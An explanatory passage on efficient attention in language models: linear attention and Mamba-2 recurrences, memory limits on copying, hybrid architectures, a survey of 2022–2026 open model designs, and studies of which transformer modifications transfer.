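Here uₜ is the head's input at token t, bₜ determines where in the table to write it, aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that fades the old contents, and cₜ determines what to read out. The layer computes a, b and c from the current token. Substituting each H into the next gives

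rₜ = Σᵢ (cₜ · bᵢ)(aᵢ₊₁ × … × aₜ) uᵢ

This is attention without the softmax. The vector c acts as a query, b as a key and u as a value, and the product of the a's reduces the weight of older tokens. If every a is 0.99, a token keeps 37% of its weight after 100 more tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The layer can retain a token's information longer by keeping the a's close to 1 for the tokens that follow.

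Because the two forms are equivalent, developers can train Mamba-2 in blocks using the attention-like form and generate text using the recurrence. Dao and Gu found that Mamba-2 became faster than an optimised implementation of softmax attention at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000. A Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters also did better on standard tests than a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open transformer trained on the same text collection.

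Later designs mostly differ in how they discard stored information. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes several of them in a common notation. The table adapts its formulas, where k and v are the current token's key and value and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

| Design | New memory | How it forgets |
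|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + kvᵀ | It doesn't |
| Lightning Attention | γS + kvᵀ | At a fixed rate for each head |
| Mamba-2 | γₜS + kvᵀ | At a rate that depends on the token |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜ(I − βₜkkᵀ)S + βₜkvᵀ | At such a rate, and it also erases what is stored under the same key |

If k has length 1 and βₜ is 1, the Gated DeltaNet update removes everything stored under k, and a later query equal to k returns exactly v. With the other updates, the same query returns a mixture of the old and new values. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a refinement called Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has a separate fading rate for each component of the key, so it can keep some kinds of information while quickly dropping others.

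### What a fixed-size memory loses

A model with a fixed-size memory can distinguish only a fixed number of texts, however well it manages that memory. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for copying. A vocabulary of D tokens allows Dᴸ strings of length L. A model whose memory can take M different states can reproduce at most M of them, so on random strings it fails at least 1 − M/Dᴸ of the time. For example, a memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, and a random token from a 50,000-word vocabulary needs about 15.6, so a model with that memory can copy at most about 2,050 random tokens. For the same reason, any model that can copy arbitrary text needs a memory that grows in proportion to the text, as the key-value cache does.

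Real text is easier to compress than random strings, and large recurrent models have spare memory, so Jelassi and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples. When the models trained only on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually with length.

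The researchers then gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity. Average loss can hide this weakness because few tokens in ordinary text require exact lookup. The larger Mamba models had enough memory to store the texts in the copying tests, so part of the problem was learning to use it.

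The order of the input matters a great deal. In another experiment, models had to find a short key in a string and report what followed it. When the string came first, the recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training, because they would have had to remember the whole string. When the key came first, they only had to remember the key until it appeared in the string, and they worked perfectly at every length. These tests used the original Mamba, which has a smaller memory than Mamba-2. Newer designs may do better, but they can't remove the limit on copying, only raise it.

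### Hybrid models

The usual compromise is to use layers that need less computation for most of the model and keep some layers that can look up individual tokens. Qiao and colleagues studied what each kind does. They trained models with up to 477 million parameters, excluding embeddings, in which every second layer used full attention. The other layers used a sliding window, Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, though the only hybrid trained at the largest size used a sliding window. All the hybrids had nearly the same average loss as a model that used full attention in every layer.

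Researchers tested hybrid models with 104 million parameters, which combine full-attention layers with layers that need less compute, on long documents. They limited each kind of layer in turn to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made predictions much worse, while limiting the others changed almost nothing. Even the recurrent layers, which could in principle carry information from the start of the text, stored little of it, so the full-attention layers did nearly all the long-range lookup.

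The layers that use less compute affected how fast that ability developed. Models with a window of 2,048 tokens learned it more slowly than those with a window of 128, because the large window already supplied most of what the model needed to predict the next token. With enough training, all the designs reached a similar level. The models were small, so these results may not hold for the largest systems.

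*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) found a larger difference between types of low-compute layer when it trained hybrids on texts of 4,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Hybrids with sliding windows handled the longer texts better than those with linear attention, but the linear-attention hybrids did better after further training on texts of 32,000 tokens.

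Some hybrids mix full and linear attention within a layer. Tan, Chen and colleagues (*HydraHead*, 2026) found that only a few heads in each layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model contributed much to finding a fact in a long text. They kept full attention for those heads and used linear attention for the rest. With full attention in one head out of eight, the model did about as well on long texts as a hybrid with full attention in one layer out of four.

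### The models of 2022 to 2026

Tan, Shen and colleagues catalogued 59 releases from 14 families of openly documented language models, up to 22 September 2026. They could classify 58 of them:

| Period | Releases | One kind of attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 16 | 9 (36%) |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 10 | 17 (63%) |

The survey lists MiniMax-M2 under May 2026, but MiniMax had released it by October 2025. With M2 moved to the correct period, hybrids account for 9 of 26 releases in the earlier period and 17 of 26 in 2026, so the trend toward hybrids holds. The hybrid count also understates the move away from full attention. Of the 27 releases listed for 2026, ten are not hybrids, and five of those use sparse attention throughout. The other five, including M2, use full attention in every layer.

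The survey also examined 11 high-scoring open models from an independent ranking. All of them kept some way to retrieve individual tokens, but only one, K2-Horizon, used full attention in every layer. The table shows seven of the 11.

| Model, 2026 | Layers that retrieve individual tokens | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | All, with full attention | None |
| GLM-5.3 | All, with sparse attention | None |
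| MiniMax-M3 | 3 with full attention, 57 with sparse attention | None |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 10 with full attention | 60 with a sliding window |
| Kimi K3 | 1 in 4, with full attention | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 1 in 4, with full attention | Gated DeltaNet |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 1 in 4, with sparse attention | Gated DeltaNet |

A sliding window also retrieves individual tokens, but only recent ones, so the table counts it among the other layers.

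Tan, Shen and colleagues warn against concluding from their survey that any kind of attention made a model better. They chose the releases in the catalogue by judgement, and several share one design. The ranked models also differ in size, training data, later training and the amount of reasoning they do before answering, so they may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to their attention layers.

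Several model families have changed the kind of attention they use. MiniMax-01 and MiniMax-M1, both from 2025, used Lightning Attention in seven of every eight layers. M1 scored only 11.63 on the million-token CorpusQA test, although one model's result can't show that its attention was the cause. MiniMax returned to full attention for M2, explaining that efficient attention still had "some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention in a production system (MiniMax, 2025). According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, the more efficient methods had damaged the model's ability to connect clues scattered across a long document. M3 then switched to sparse attention in all but three layers, which reduces the number of comparisons while keeping individual tokens available. Alibaba's Qwen has instead moved toward recurrence. It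 used full attention until 2025, and many of its models since then have used Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of their layers.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the strongest closed models include similar changes. The catalogue covers only publicly documented designs, and it contains no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. OpenAI and Google have both used hybrid designs in their open models, though their closed models may differ. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses full attention in 18 of its 36 layers, and Google's Gemma 4 has one full-attention layer for every four or five sliding-window layers.

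### What has changed in the 2017 block

The rest of the transformer block has changed too, mostly through small substitutions:

| Part | 2017 transformer | Common in open models by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Layer normalisation, after each layer | RMS normalisation, before each layer |
| Activation in the feed-forward layer | Sets negative numbers to zero | SwiGLU, which adds a learned gate |
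| Positions | Sines and cosines added to embeddings | Rotation of queries and keys |
| Keys and values | Separate for each head | Shared within groups of heads, or compressed |
| Feed-forward layer | One network for every token | Often a mixture of experts |

RMS normalisation divides a vector by the typical size of its numbers without first subtracting their mean. SwiGLU computes two versions of the expanded vector and uses one to scale the other, number by number. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This adds parameters without adding much compute. MiniMax-M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, but only 9.8 billion are active for any one token, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

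The core of the 2017 design remains. Attention layers match queries with keys and average the values, usually with a softmax and always with several heads. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, and residual connections run around both layers.

Researchers have proposed many other changes, but few have improved results in a fair comparison. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-created more than 40 of them at Google in an encoder–decoder transformer with 223 million parameters. They kept either the parameters or the compute about equal and tested each version on pretraining, three language tasks and translation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

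SwiGLU and RMS normalisation helped without slowing the model down, and mixtures of experts helped by adding parameters at about the same compute. Many of the other successful changes came from researchers using the same software as Narang and colleagues, which suggests that an improvement can depend on details of the code. Errors in the re-created versions could also explain some failures, so the team wrote to the inventors of 12 methods. The six who replied all confirmed that the versions were correct.

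Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer changes. Each was tried in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and scored on 12 language tests. Six changes improved the average score by more than the usual variation between runs, six made it worse and seven made no clear difference. Only two improvements remained after a correction for the number of changes tested, and one of those versions failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, still uses the softmax but sets the weights of tokens that score below average to exactly zero.

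One version in this test removed the softmax and gave each token its own weight, without making the weights add up to 1. Its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline, but its average test score fell from 48% to 32%. Zhao and colleagues trained every version with the same settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage. Their training texts were also only 1,024 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't show any benefit on long contexts, where replacements for softmax attention would be most useful.
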